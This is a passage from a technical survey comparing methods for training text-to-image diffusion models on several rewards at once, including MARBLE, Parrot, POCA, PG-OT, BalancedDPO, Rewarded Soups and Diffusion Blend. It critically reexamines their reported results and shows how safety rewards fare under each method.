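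The last component smooths the weights. Each new weight is 70% of its previous smoothed value plus 30% of the latest calculated value. Without smoothing, a batch in which every image fails its GenEval prompt could leave GenEval with almost no weight for ten steps. Smoothing limits the drop, so a weight of 0.30 falls only to 0.21.

Proposition 1 also shows that MARBLE is close to the methods it criticises. In nine steps out of ten, it trains on a weighted sum of separately normalised advantages, as they do, except that its weights change. These steps also lose the guarantee that no reward gets worse, because MARBLE calculates the weights for gradients scaled to length 1 but applies them to the unscaled gradients. With the aesthetic and fidelity gradients above, each weight is one half, so the weighted sum points in the same direction as the plain sum and lowers fidelity. Normalising the advantages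 makes such a large imbalance less likely, but the paper still describes the gradients' scales as drastically different.

The MARBLE paper presents its method as the first to balance several rewards in reinforcement learning for diffusion models. Five months earlier, however, Lyu and colleagues had published a method that computes a separate advantage for each reward when training an image generator, so MARBLE's new contribution is using gradients to set the weights.

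### The five-reward test

The researchers tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval, text rendering, PickScore, CLIPScore and HPS together. Training started from the model without classifier-free guidance, a technique that strengthens the prompt's influence by comparing predictions made with and without the prompt. The table gives the untuned model's scores with and without guidance.

| Model | PickScore | CLIPScore | HPS | GenEval | Text rendering | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
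|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned, no guidance | 20.51 | 0.237 | 0.204 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 5.13 | −0.58 | 2.02 |
| Untuned, with guidance | 22.34 | 0.285 | 0.279 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 5.36 | 0.85 | 3.03 |
| Flow-GRPO, GenEval only | 22.51 | 0.293 | 0.274 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 5.32 | 1.06 | 3.18 |
| Flow-GRPO, text only | 22.41 | 0.290 | 0.280 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 5.32 | 0.95 | 3.15 |
| Flow-GRPO, PickScore only | 23.50 | 0.280 | 0.316 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 5.90 | 1.29 | 3.37 |
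| DiffusionNFT, in stages | 23.80 | 0.293 | 0.331 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 6.01 | 1.49 | 3.49 |
| DiffusionNFT, summed rewards | 21.53 | 0.267 | 0.300 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 6.15 | 1.16 | 3.04 |
| MARBLE | 22.83 | 0.286 | 0.355 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 6.59 | 1.53 | 3.52 |

A single MARBLE model scores within 0.01 of the GenEval specialist and beats the text specialist on the text specialist's own test. It improves on the untuned model on all five training rewards, though CLIPScore rises only from 0.285 to 0.286 when the untuned model uses guidance. Training runs at 0.97 times the speed of the summed baseline and uses 14% more memory. Applying the full rule at every step would reduce the speed to 0.56 times that of the baseline.

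The comparison with summed rewards does not fit the researchers' explanation. If specialist samples were the main problem, the damage should have appeared on the specialist objectives, GenEval and text rendering. The model trained on summed rewards scores 0.92 on GenEval, against 0.94 for MARBLE, and 0.91 on text rendering, against 0.96, although the researchers describe it as substantially worse on both. Its large losses are on general quality. Its PickScore and CLIPScore are below even those of the untuned model with guidance, although it was trained on both rewards.

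A plain sum tends to follow the rewards with the widest spread, which would explain the pattern better. GenEval and text-rendering scores can differ between images by as much as 1, while CLIPScore, HPS and PickScore (which Zheng and colleagues divided by 26) vary much less. *MARBLE* also tests a sum with doubled weights on GenEval and text rendering, which the plain sum already handled well, and PickScore fell further, to 21.06. No run gave the three neglected rewards more weight, so the test doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that manual weights cannot solve the problem.

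Training in stages beats MARBLE clearly on PickScore and slightly on CLIPScore, ties on GenEval and loses on the other metrics. Its drawback is that the schedule has to be designed by hand. The staged method also sums rewards, since Zheng and colleagues included the three quality rewards, equally weighted, in the GenEval and text stages. Summing evidently can work well when each prompt is scored only on the rewards that apply to it.

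#### The composite score and the human ratings

The researchers rank the models overall by converting each column to standard deviations from its average, then averaging across the eight columns. MARBLE scores 1.12 and staged training 1.02. This lead depends on which other models are in the table, since they affect the averages and standard deviations. The table also includes three other untuned generators. Without the unguided base model, whose scores are far below the rest, MARBLE's lead shrinks from 0.10 to 0.05. Without the summed baseline as well, staged training leads by 0.09.

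The researchers also count HPS among four held-out metrics on which MARBLE ranks first, but HPS was a training reward, so only three were held out. Those three are weak checks because MARBLE trained on closely related preference scorers. Passaro and colleagues discount the held-out scores of the staged DiffusionNFT model for the same reason.

Human ratings are better evidence in MARBLE's favour. Twenty people rated 30 images from each of three models on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had made them.

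| Model | Match with prompt | Image quality |
|---|---|---|
| DiffusionNFT, summed rewards | 3.60 | 2.79 |
| DiffusionNFT, in stages | 4.26 | 3.58 |
| MARBLE | 4.63 | 4.41 |

The researchers do not claim statistical significance, and 30 images is a small sample. But the gap in image quality between MARBLE and staged training is large, which suggests that the lower PickScore did not make the pictures look worse. In the same study, the correlation with people's quality ratings was only 0.17 for PickScore, compared with 0.66 for HPS. Part of the HPS correlation may reflect MARBLE's high average on both HPS and the quality ratings.

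### What produces the improvement

The researchers measured conflict by comparing each update with the five separate reward gradients. The averaged update opposed at least one reward in four of the five batches sampled (80%). MARBLE's update opposed none, which the minimum-norm rule guarantees. The measurement used the full rule, but MARBLE takes a shortcut in nine out of ten steps.

The averaged update in this measurement was the mean of the five gradients from separate advantages, not the summed baseline. By Proposition 1, this is the same as using fixed equal weights on those advantages. The researchers also trained a model this way, and it did fairly well despite the conflicts.

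| Training method | GenEval | Text rendering | PickScore | CLIPScore | HPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed rewards | 0.92 | 0.91 | 21.53 | 0.267 | 0.300 |
| Separate advantages, fixed equal weights | 0.86 | 0.89 | 22.64 | 0.272 | 0.346 |
| MARBLE | 0.93 | 0.96 | 22.62 | 0.283 | 0.355 |
| MARBLE, full rule at every step | 0.92 | 0.92 | 21.32 | 0.267 | 0.301 |
| MARBLE, weak smoothing (10% old, 90% new) | 0.86 | 0.80 | 21.52 | 0.261 | 0.292 |

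Separate advantages with equal weights account for all of MARBLE's gain over the sum on PickScore and 84% of its gain on HPS, but less than a third on CLIPScore. They lower the GenEval and text-rendering scores, but changing the weights during training restores both. GenEval's weight often rose to about 0.3, while the HPS weight mostly stayed below 0.2. Fixed weights that favored the same rewards might have done as well, but MARBLE does not test them.

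The version closest to the theory, which applies the full rule at every step, scores almost the same as the summed baseline. The researchers attribute this to noise, since weights from a single batch fluctuate a lot. That is plausible, because weak smoothing also did badly. But it means the guarantee against conflict did not produce the good results by itself. Much of the benefit seems to come from weights that change slowly and favour the harder rewards.

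MARBLE also needs more tuning than its description suggests. Recalculating the weights every 20 steps instead of every 10 lowered PickScore from 22.83 to 21.97, and raising the smoothing from 70% to 90% lowered text rendering from 0.96 to 0.89. Training failed altogether when the gradients weren't scaled. The best results came from ending with a short period of equal weights, which is itself a small schedule. Small differences between versions may be due to chance, since the paper reports a PickScore of 22.62 for MARBLE's default settings in one table and 22.83 in another.

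Later work suggests that a fixed sum of rewards can still be competitive. *DiffusionRVGE* (Wang and Pang, 2026) trained the same generator on the same five rewards. Its algorithm uses a set of finished images to estimate which changes to a picture tend to raise its score, then moves the model in that direction. Wang and Pang measured general quality with a plain sum of PickScore (divided by 26), CLIPScore and HPS. On prompts for GenEval and text rendering, they used that sum only as a minimum standard relative to the other images in the group.

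Wang and Pang's model scored 0.94 on GenEval, 0.92 on text rendering and 23.82 on PickScore. It matched or beat staged DiffusionNFT on seven of the eight metrics and took 404 GPU-hours to train, compared with an estimated 2,000 or more for staged DiffusionNFT. MARBLE scored higher on text rendering and on the aesthetic score (6.59 against 5.95), but a full point lower on PickScore. Wang and Pang changed both the learning algorithm and the treatment of rewards, so their result does not isolate the effect of the sum, but it shows that a model can do well on all five rewards without a separate gradient for each.

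### Harmlessness under the minimum-norm rule

None of MARBLE's five rewards measured harmlessness, and the rule's effect on it would depend on the prompts. Where a safety gradient is in the minority, as in Vári-Kakas and colleagues' illustration, the rule stops the other rewards from overriding it. On benign prompts, the same property can give noise too much weight. For example, four quality gradients might agree while small differences in the safety classifier's scores for images of fruit bowls produce a fifth gradient that is pure noise, at right angles to the others. If all five are scaled to length 1, the rule gives the noise half the total weight, compared with one-fifth under equal weights.

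Unsafe prompts are harder still. In the accident scene, A and B are the gory images. If each image pushes the model in an unrelated direction with equal force, a reward's gradient is its list of four advantages. Fidelity gives (1.30, 0.56, −0.56, −1.30) and harmlessness gives (−1, −1, 1, 1), so the angle between the gradients is about 158 degrees. The gradients have the same length, so the rule weights them equally. The update is proportional to (0.30, −0.44, 0.44, −0.30), the same as with separate normalisation, and it still makes the gory image A more likely. Average harmlessness does rise slightly, so the rule's guarantee holds.

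The update is also weak, less than a fifth as long as either gradient. Hu and colleagues observed the same effect in an image-classification experiment, where an attacker submitted a gradient opposed to one participant's. The rule gave nearly all the weight to the two opposing gradients, which almost cancelled, so training made little progress. Their remedy caps the weight of any one gradient, but this gives up the guarantee against conflict. For an image generator, the cap would help training continue but would not give harmlessness priority over fidelity. The developer wants the model to give up some fidelity on an unsafe prompt, but cannot specify that preference with a rule designed to avoid sacrificing any reward.

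## Learning from images that no other image beats on every score

Another group of methods avoids weights by using only the order of the scores. One image dominates another if it is at least as good on every reward and better on at least one:

x dominates y if rₖ(x) ≥ rₖ(y) for every reward k, and rₖ(x) > rₖ(y) for at least one k

The algorithm compares the images made from one prompt, finds those that no other image dominates, and trains the model to make more like them. These images are the group's Pareto front, or best front.

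### What dominance keeps

In the original four-image example, B dominates A and C, and D dominates C, so only B and D remain. The developer has set no weights, and multiplying the aesthetic scores by ten would not change the result. But D, the most attractive image, remains even though it does not match the prompt.

Selecting images by dominance will always keep an image like D, because no other image can dominate the one with the single highest score on a reward, however bad its other scores are. That includes an image that got its high score by exploiting a flaw in the scorer. In Hong and colleagues' example of a handbag and a toaster, the flawed picture would even dominate the clean one on HPS, prompt match and the object detector.

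Selecting pictures by dominance can also reinforce unsafe ones. In the accident scene, A and B both show the gore, but A is more faithful, so A dominates B. Of the two harmless pictures, C dominates D. This leaves A and C undominated, so training would reinforce A, which the developer has ruled out. The bowl of fruit gives the same result, because the classifier's tiny differences put the pictures in the same order and dominance ignores the size of the gap.

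Dominance therefore suits qualities that a developer is willing to trade in any proportion, but not a requirement such as a ban on gore. The developer could apply a safety test first, as a veto does, and compare only the pictures that pass. In the accident scene, only C and D would pass, and C would win. None of the methods below applies such a test first.

### Parrot: updating on the survivors

*Parrot* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses dominance to tune Stable Diffusion 1.5 on four rewards: aesthetics, general preference, CLIP's score for how well the picture matches the text, and an estimate of whether the picture evokes positive emotions. It also trains a prompt expander, a language model that adds detail to a short prompt such as "A shiba inu".

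For each reward in turn, the program expands the prompt, adds a marker that names the reward, and generates a batch of images. It scores every image on all four rewards and sets the reward to zero for any image that another one dominates. The generator's update is then

Σₖ (1/n) Σ over the n survivors Σₜ rₖ(x) · ∇ log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c)

The method learns only from images that no other image dominates, but it still multiplies each image's update by its raw score for each of the four rewards and adds up the results. A reward that produces larger numbers therefore has more influence.

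In batches of 256 images, 20% to 30% survived the filter. Four unrelated rewards would leave about 44 images (17%) on average, and two would leave about six. The filter removes fewer images as the developer adds rewards, because an image is removed only if another image beats it on every reward.

Lee and colleagues tested the models on 1,632 prompts, with 32 images for each.

| Model | Match with the user's prompt | Aesthetics | Preference | Positive emotion |
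|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.232 | 0.576 | 0.193 | 0.301 |
| DPOK on an equally weighted sum | 0.234 | 0.581 | 0.193 | 0.301 |
| Parrot, generator only | 0.251 | 0.707 | 0.334 | 0.305 |
| Parrot, expander only | 0.166 | 0.649 | 0.262 | 0.313 |
| Parrot, both | 0.167 | 0.740 | 0.341 | 0.313 |

Tuning only the generator improved all four scores. When the expander was tuned too, the match with the user's own prompt fell 28% below that of the untuned model, even though Parrot steers generation with both the original and the expanded prompt to prevent such drift. In the expander's update, the match reward is based on how well the picture fits the expanded prompt, so it does not penalize the expander for departing from the user's words.

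For each of 100 prompts, 20 raters saw the original prompt and chose the best of five models' pictures on each of four qualities. Parrot came first on all four, including prompt match, so the CLIP score may overstate how far its pictures drift from the prompt.

It is less clear how much of Parrot's success comes from filtering out dominated images. Parrot did better than a version without this filter in a comparison on 1,000 pictures of animals, but the main results do not include that version. DPOK is a different algorithm, so its low scores don't isolate the filter's effect either.

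### POCA: learning from the worst images too

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Parrot's rule more directly in *POCA*. They tuned AnyText, a generator designed for images that contain text, on CLIPScore, HPS and a text-recognition reward. POCA uses the best front as positive examples and the worst front, the images that dominate no other image, as negative ones. It gives every other image an advantage of zero.

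In the four-image example, A and C form the worst front, so every image is on one front or the other and none is removed. POCA generates 16 images per prompt. If its three rewards were unrelated, roughly three-quarters of those images would be on at least one front, so the filter would remove few.

The table gives results for English text. The harmonic mean combines the three rewards into one number that is high only when all three are high.

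| Training | Text correct | CLIPScore | HPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (AnyText) | 70.4% | 0.883 | 0.262 |
| GRPO on an equally weighted sum | 72.5% | 0.897 | 0.271 |
| Best front only (Parrot's rule) | 72.3% | 0.899 | 0.271 |
| Worst front only | 72.7% | 0.902 | 0.271 |
| Both fronts | 73.8% | 0.900 | 0.270 |
| Harmonic mean of the rewards | 74.0% | 0.903 | 0.268 |
| POCA (both fronts and a curriculum) | 76.5% | 0.899 | 0.269 |

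Parrot's rule did no better than the plain sum. Using both fronts improved text accuracy by 1.3 percentage points over the sum, but the harmonic mean did about as well without any sorting. Results for Chinese text were similar, with 67.8% for the sum, 68.7% for both fronts and 69.1% for the harmonic mean.

The largest improvement in English came from the curriculum, which controls the order of the prompts. Before each of the three training stages, the program tests how accurately the current model spells the text in every prompt and ranks the prompts by difficulty. Easy prompts drop from 60% of the first stage to 10% of the last, while hard prompts rise from 10% to 30%. The ranking uses only the text reward, which may explain why text accuracy improved while CLIPScore and HPS fell slightly.

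Twenty-two people compared 50 sets of images and preferred POCA to both AnyText and the GRPO baseline for text accuracy, prompt following and appearance. They judged images from the full method, so their ratings do not separate the effect of dominance from that of the curriculum.

### Moving images towards the front

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, use the front as a target. Their method, PG-OT, rests on a particular explanation of reward hacking. Methods that follow a scorer's gradient often minimise

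C − Σ wₖrₖ

with the same constant C for every prompt. But prompts differ in how high a good picture can score. Ba and colleagues argue that one global target pushes some prompts past their limit, where the model can raise the score only by exploiting the scorer.

The argument has a gap when applied to this loss because C is a constant. It disappears when the algorithm computes the gradient, so any other value would give the same updates. The sounder part of the argument is that nothing in the loss determines when the model should stop.

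PG-OT provides a stopping point for each prompt. Before training, the model draws 50 pictures per prompt, and the program records the scores of those on the best front. During training, it takes new pictures that the front dominates and solves an optimal transport problem, which means finding the cheapest way to move one set of points onto another:

minimise Σ γᵢⱼ · ‖r(xᵢ) − r(yⱼ)‖²

Here r(xᵢ) is the list of scores for a new picture, r(yⱼ) is a point on the front, and γᵢⱼ is the amount moved from r(xᵢ) to r(yⱼ). Training then updates the model to reduce this loss, following the scorers' gradients as DRaFT does.

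Later in training, PG-OT stops using the recorded front and instead moves each image towards the current images that dominate it. In the four-image example, A would move towards B, while C would move towards both B and D, so part of C's training would favour an unfaithful image. In the accident scene, only A dominates B, so B would move towards A, which is also gory.

#### Removing unreliable scorers

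Ba and colleagues also blame weak scorers. In their tests, CLIP matched people's choices between images 60% of the time, HPS 73%, and ICT and HP 88% each. ICT, HP and one of the two test sets come from their own earlier work, so the comparison may favour those two scorers.

Every 100 steps, GPT-4o checks the images for signs of collapse. If it finds any, the program drops the scorer responsible and returns to an earlier version of the model. It dropped HPS at step 200 and CLIP at step 600, so the last phase of training used only ICT and HP.

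The researchers compared each tuned model with the untuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo. The joint domination rate is the share of comparisons in which the tuned model's image scores better on every reward, and the joint collapse rate is the share in which it scores worse on every reward. If the tuned model had an independent 50% chance of scoring better on each reward and otherwise scored worse, both rates would be 25% for two rewards and about 6% for four.

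| Model | Wins on ICT | Wins on HP | Wins on CLIP | Wins on HPS | Better on ICT and HP | Better on all four | Worse on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on HP only | 52.5% | 90.3% | 44.3% | 57.3% | 36.2% | 13.7% | 4.1% |
| Best weighted sum | 50.8% | 56.4% | 46.5% | 86.0% | 28.3% | 13.4% | 2.6% |
| PG-OT | 56.4% | 85.2% | 43.6% | 61.7% | 48.0% | 17.1% | 2.4% |

PG-OT has the best joint results, but its headline gain of 11 percentage points on ICT and HP together is doubtful. The gain is measured against the HP-only model, which is reported to win on both scores in 36.2% of cases. But that model wins on ICT in 52.5% of cases and on HP in 90.3%, so it must win on both in at least 42.8%. The joint and separate win rates may treat ties differently or come from different images, but the real gain could be about half as large.

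PG-OT also scored below the untuned model on CLIP more often than above it, although its average CLIP score rose. Some loss of prompt match would be consistent with removing CLIP from training.

Removing scorers accounts for much of the benefit. With the recorded front and all four scorers, 7.4% of cases improved on every reward and 7.2% got worse on every reward, close to what chance would give. Adding the removal step raised the first figure to 14.9% and lowered the second to 4.3%. *Strong Reward Only*, a closely related paper, likewise concludes that using several rewards does not alone prevent reward hacking and that the result depends on how reliable the scorers are. However, the removal step would be risky with a safety reward. If GPT-4o identified the safety scorer as the cause of a collapse, training would continue with nothing to discourage harm.

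Ten people also compared pictures in a test with 300 prompts. They preferred PG-OT to the untuned model 76% of the time, to the weighted sum 80% of the time and to the HP-only model 61% of the time. Every percentage in this test matches a whole number out of 93, so each comparison may rest on fewer than 300 judgements. The smaller lead over the HP-only model suggests that much of the improvement comes from using HP as a reward.

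### Choosing pairs by dominance

Preference optimisation needs pairs of better and worse images, and dominance can supply these too. Lee, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models*, call their method CaPO. They generated 16 images for each of 100,000 prompts and scored them for general preference, prompt match and aesthetics. CaPO first converts each score into the image's average chance of beating the other images for its prompt:

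calibrated reward of image i = the average of σ(rᵢ − rⱼ) over all other images j

The function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability, so every calibrated reward lies between 0 and 1. In the four-image example, D's aesthetic score of 7.5 becomes 0.87 and A's score of 5 becomes 0.24.

CaPO takes the better image of each pair from the best front and the worse one from the worst front, leaving out images on both fronts. It then averages each image's calibrated rewards with equal weights. Training adjusts the model until its preference for one image over the other matches the gap between their averages.

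The better image in a pair does not have to beat the other on every score. CaPO could pair D with A, although only A follows the prompt. Applying the formula to the unadjusted fidelity scores gives D an average of 0.61 and A an average of 0.45, so training favours D. If the developer instead treats ignoring the prompt as a certain loss on fidelity, A leads by 0.54 to 0.52. The calibration removes differences in scale, but the developer still has to decide how serious a one-point fidelity failure is.

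On Stable Diffusion XL, choosing pairs by dominance instead of by the sum of calibrated rewards raised the win rate for aesthetics from 75.0% to 79.2%. The win rate for general preference stayed at 61.2%, and the prompt-match score rose only from 0.834 to 0.839. A separate change to how much each noise level counts in the loss had a larger effect, raising the win rate from 70.8% to 79.2% for aesthetics and from 56.5% to 61.2% for general preference.

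These win rates come from the scorers used in training. On GenEval, a more independent check, CaPO raised the overall score from 0.55 to 0.59. Counting improved from 0.39 to 0.48, while position stayed at 0.15.

### Letting the scorers vote

Tamboli, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *BalancedDPO*, choose the better image of each pair by majority vote. Scorer k casts a vote sₖ of +1 if it rates the first image at least as high as the second, and −1 otherwise. The label and the loss are

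s = sign(Σ sₖ), loss = −log σ(β·s·ℓ)

where ℓ measures how far the tuned model has shifted towards the first image and away from the second, relative to a reference model. A vote ignores both the scale of a score and the margin of victory. The reference model is normally the original generator, but BalancedDPO replaces it with the current model every 100 steps.

The scorers were HPS, CLIP, PickScore and the aesthetic score. The table gives win rates against Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the Pick-a-Pic prompts.

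| How training labels the pairs | HPS | CLIP | PickScore | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore alone | 80.5% | 58.3% | 43.8% | 47.8% |
| Sum of raw scores | 69.7% | 31.7% | 53.5% | 53.5% |
| Sum of normalised scores | 84.3% | 42.5% | 60.3% | 62.2% |
| Majority vote | 85.2% | 78.5% | 64.3% | 69.4% |
| Majority vote, reference model never replaced | 63.0% | 60.9% | 47.1% | 53.9% |

The vote beat both sums, by far the most on CLIP, but only with the moving reference model. Each replacement of the reference model also resets the penalty for change, so the trained model can drift far from the original in small steps.

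The win rates make the improvement look larger than it is. The average CLIP score rose from 0.369 to 0.377, an increase of less than a fifth of the standard deviation among the untuned model's images, and PickScore barely changed. The same four scorers labelled the training pairs and scored the results, and no human ratings were used as a check. The model trained on PickScore alone lost to the untuned model on PickScore more often than it won, which suggests individual runs are not very reliable.

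#### How a vote can overrule a safety scorer

None of the four scorers measures harmlessness. Tamboli and colleagues show one prompt for which only their model drew a safe picture, but a single example is weak evidence.

Suppose the developer adds a safety scorer. In the version of the accident scene where the gory image A is both more faithful and more attractive than the harmless image C, A gets the fidelity and aesthetics votes and C gets only the harmlessness vote, so the preference data would label A as the better image. C has the best possible harmlessness score and A the worst, but the safety scorer still has only one vote.

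A safety scorer added to BalancedDPO's four scorers could break a two-to-two tie, but it would be outvoted whenever three of the others favored the other picture. Tamboli and colleagues allow weighted votes, but to win every time, the safety scorer would need more weight than the other four combined. It would then also decide between two harmless pictures of fruit bowls whose safety scores differed by only 0.01, even if all the other scorers favored the other picture. A developer could avoid both problems by letting the safety scorer decide only when exactly one of the two pictures counts as harmful, and leaving all other pairs to the vote.

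### A benchmark of contradictory aims

People can also settle such conflicts when they label the data. *YINYANG-ALIGN* (Das, Narsupalli and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built around six pairs of competing aims. Four pairs set artistic freedom against faithfulness to the prompt, visual realism, verifiability or cultural sensitivity. The other two set emotional impact against neutrality, and originality against reference to existing styles.

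The researchers generated ten pictures per prompt with Stable Diffusion XL and Midjourney 6. Vision-language models scored the pictures, and ten people checked about 50,000 of them, leaving 40,000 after the check. On the 5,000 pictures that all ten people labelled, their agreement had a kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Each example pairs a chosen picture with a rejected one, so the labels already reflect a preference. For an oil portrait of Albert Einstein, the chosen pictures follow the prompt closely and the rejected ones add surreal elements. A user who wanted a freer interpretation might prefer the rejected ones, even when annotators largely agree on the choice.

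Das and colleagues also propose a training method, which goes back to weighted sums. Within each pair of aims, it combines two losses:

f = α·(loss for one aim) + (1 − α)·(loss for the other)

It then adds the six results using another set of weights. The developer has 19 numbers to choose, including the settings for regularisation and for the balance between individual pairs and the total.

None of the six pairs sets prompt fidelity directly against harmlessness. The closest pair is cultural sensitivity against artistic freedom. Its prompts come from two collections of memes, one assembled for research on hateful content.

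## Choosing the balance after training

The methods described so far build one compromise into the model, so every user gets the same one. An illustrator working on a repair manual needs the right number of screws, while a poster designer may accept a missing detail in return for a more attractive picture. In the four-image example, the illustrator would choose B, which follows the prompt, but the designer might prefer D, the most attractive image.

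In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) object that engineers have to settle such trade-offs before training, when they don't yet know what users will want. The ratings behind a reward model may also come from a small group of paid workers, mostly in the United States, whose tastes then apply to everyone. In *Diffusion Blend*, Cheng, Doudi and colleagues (2026) add that the right balance varies by prompt and deployment.

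Training a separate model for every balance soon becomes impractical. If the weights sum to 1 and change in steps of 0.1, two rewards need 11 models, three need 66 and five need 1,001. Training one specialist model per reward and combining the specialists afterwards takes less compute.

### Averaging the specialists' parameters

Rewarded Soups, the method of Rame and colleagues, starts every specialist from the same pretrained model, tunes each on its own reward and averages their parameters:

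θ = Σ wₖθₖ

Here θₖ is the list of parameters of specialist k, and the weights wₖ sum to 1. The result is a single model of the usual size, so generating a picture takes no longer than before. Changing the balance requires recomputing the average with different weights, but no further training.

A network's output is not a linear function of its parameters, so there is no guarantee that an average of two good models will be good. Rame and colleagues state the condition that the average has to meet:

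Rⱼ(Σ wₖθₖ) ≥ Σ wₖRⱼ(θₖ) for every reward j

The left side is the averaged model's score on reward j. The right side is the average score from picking a specialist at random for each picture, with probabilities wₖ. Such mixtures make the set of attainable results convex. If the averaged model scores below the right side, the developer would do better to pick specialists at random.

The condition tends to hold when the specialists stay close to their shared starting point, because averaging parameters over short distances has nearly the same effect as averaging the models' outputs. Similar rewards also help. Rame and colleagues analyse a simplified case in which each reward falls with the squared distance from its own best parameters. The straight line between two specialists contains all the best compromises if each reward falls equally fast in every direction, but the best compromises can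 lie off that line if the rewards are sensitive to different parameters.

To test the method on images, Rame and colleagues tuned two copies of a 2.2-billion-parameter diffusion model, one for each of two aesthetic scorers, Ava and Cafe. They generated 10,000 images, kept the half that each scorer rated higher, and trained the corresponding copy on those images in the ordinary way, giving more weight to images with higher scores. Averaging the two tuned models gave better compromises than training on a weighted sum of the scores. Giving the Cafe model 10% or 20% of the weight in the average even produced a higher Ava score than the Ava model achieved alone.

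The result reversed when Rame and colleagues added a safety reward, based on a detector that compares a picture's CLIP encoding with those of unsafe words. Training on the weighted sum of all three rewards then beat averaging three specialists. They suggest this happened because the safety reward conflicted with image quality, since the detector flagged poor pictures less often. When rewards conflict, the specialists' weights move further apart, which makes averaging less reliable. They propose training one model on the sum first, then training the specialists from it. The test used ordinary captions, so it does not show how an averaged model would respond to requests for harmful pictures.

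### Mixing the specialists during generation

In an image-captioning test, Rame and colleagues got better results by averaging the specialists' predictions instead of their parameters, but this meant running both models. Diffusion Blend does something similar at every denoising step of an image generator.

Suppose each specialist has reached the ideal solution for its own reward, pₖ = q·exp(rₖ/β)/Zₖ. The ideal model for the weighted sum is then

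q · exp(Σ wₖrₖ/β) / Z, which is proportional to Π pₖ^(wₖ)

The weights sum to 1, so the factors of q multiply to give q again. In principle, the specialists are therefore enough to produce any balance. But the formula multiplies the probabilities of finished pictures, and nobody can compute those probabilities for a diffusion model, so practical methods combine the specialists' individual denoising steps.

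#### Why the mixture is only approximate

A half-finished picture xₜ could become many different finished pictures. Cheng and colleagues show that tuning on a reward r adds a push to the original model's denoising direction. The push leads towards half-finished pictures with a higher value of

V(xₜ) = β · log E[exp(r(x₀)/β)]

where E averages over the finished pictures x₀ that the original model could produce from xₜ. Diffusion Blend averages the specialists' directions using the user's weights, which amounts to following the weighted average of their V values. The logarithm and the exponential make this different from the V of the weighted sum.

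Suppose β is 0.1 and a half-finished picture is equally likely to become faithful but ugly (fidelity 1, beauty 0) or beautiful but unfaithful (fidelity 0, beauty 1). Both outcomes score 0.5 on an equally weighted sum, so V for the sum is 0.50. But V for fidelity alone is 0.93, because a fidelity specialist can steer towards the faithful outcome. V for beauty alone is likewise 0.93, so the average of the two is 0.93. A second half-finished picture is certain to score 0.6 on both qualities, so its V is 0.60 by either calculation. Training on the sum would favour the second picture, but mixing the specialists favours the first, although it cannot end up both faithful and beautiful.

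The error shrinks in the later denoising steps, when each half-finished picture has only one likely outcome and V is close to that outcome's reward. A stronger KL penalty also reduces it. With β at 10, the average V of the uncertain picture falls to 0.51, and mixing favours the reliable compromise. Cheng and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error and warn that their method may fail when β is very small.

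#### Results against training on the weighted sum

Cheng and colleagues tuned two copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DPOK, one on ImageReward, which they used to measure how well images matched their prompts, and one on VILA, an aesthetic scorer. The 25 training prompts described coloured objects, such as "a green cup and a blue cell phone", and the 1,000 test prompts were similar. They also trained a new model for each balance, using the weighted sum of the two rewards.

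Each cell in the table gives the ImageReward score, then the VILA score. The untuned model scores −0.22 and −0.14. The last row is calculated from the two specialists' scores.

| Method | ImageReward weight 0.2 | ImageReward weight 0.5 | ImageReward weight 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on weighted sum | 0.24 / 0.38 | 0.34 / 0.14 | 0.43 / −0.11 |
| Diffusion Blend | 0.05 / 0.38 | 0.27 / 0.21 | 0.36 / −0.01 |
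| Diffusion Blend, one specialist per step | 0.07 / 0.36 | 0.31 / 0.14 | 0.37 / −0.04 |
| Rewarded Soups | −0.20 / 0.23 | −0.12 / −0.04 | 0.21 / −0.14 |
| Random specialist per picture | −0.07 / 0.34 | 0.11 / 0.15 | 0.29 / −0.04 |

At equal weights, Diffusion Blend matched the weighted reward achieved by training on the sum. At the other two settings, it achieved about 93% of that training's improvement. Rewarded Soups achieved between 24% and 65% of the improvement. It also scored lower on both rewards than a random choice of specialist at every setting, so the condition that Rame and colleagues rely on did not hold here. Prompt match and beauty are less alike than two aesthetic scores, and reinforcement learning may have moved these specialists further apart.

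Cheng and colleagues treat training on the sum as the best attainable result, but their runs did not reach the optimum. With a weight of 0.8, the model trained on the sum scored higher on ImageReward than the specialist trained on ImageReward alone (0.43 against 0.41). The comparison also uses only the two training rewards, so it can't show whether either method exploited flaws in them.

The third row of the table gives results for a faster version that picks one specialist at random for each denoising step, with probabilities equal to the user's weights. Cheng and colleagues prove that, with infinitely small steps, this version gives the same distribution of pictures as averaging the directions. In practice, its scores were close to those from averaging.

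Diffusion Blend kept most of its average gain as Cheng and colleagues added rewards, including one for small JPEG files, which conflicts with fine detail. With equal weights, its average gain per reward over the untuned model was 0.46 for two rewards, 0.45 for three and 0.41 for four. Rewarded Soups gained 0.14, 0.07 and 0.05. Cheng and colleagues did not report results for models trained on the sum of the rewards in the three- and four-reward tests. Their test on the larger Stable Diffusion XL used a single prompt.

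A user can adjust the strength of the KL penalty in the same way, by mixing a specialist with the original model:

(1 − s) · original direction + s · specialist's direction

This approximates a model tuned with a penalty of β/s, so s = 0.5 doubles the penalty and s = 2 halves it. In tests with ImageReward, the average reward closely followed that of models retrained at each strength.

### Changing the objective to make the mixture exact

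*Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* removes the approximation by changing the training objective. At each step, the value of a half-finished picture is the average reward it would get if the original model completed it. The objective applies no logarithm or exponential to this average, so the value for a weighted sum of rewards is exactly the weighted sum of the values for the individual rewards. In the example above, the uncertain picture would be worth 0.5 for fidelity, 0.5 for beauty and 0.5 for their equally weighted sum, so the mixture would correctly favour the picture worth 0.6.

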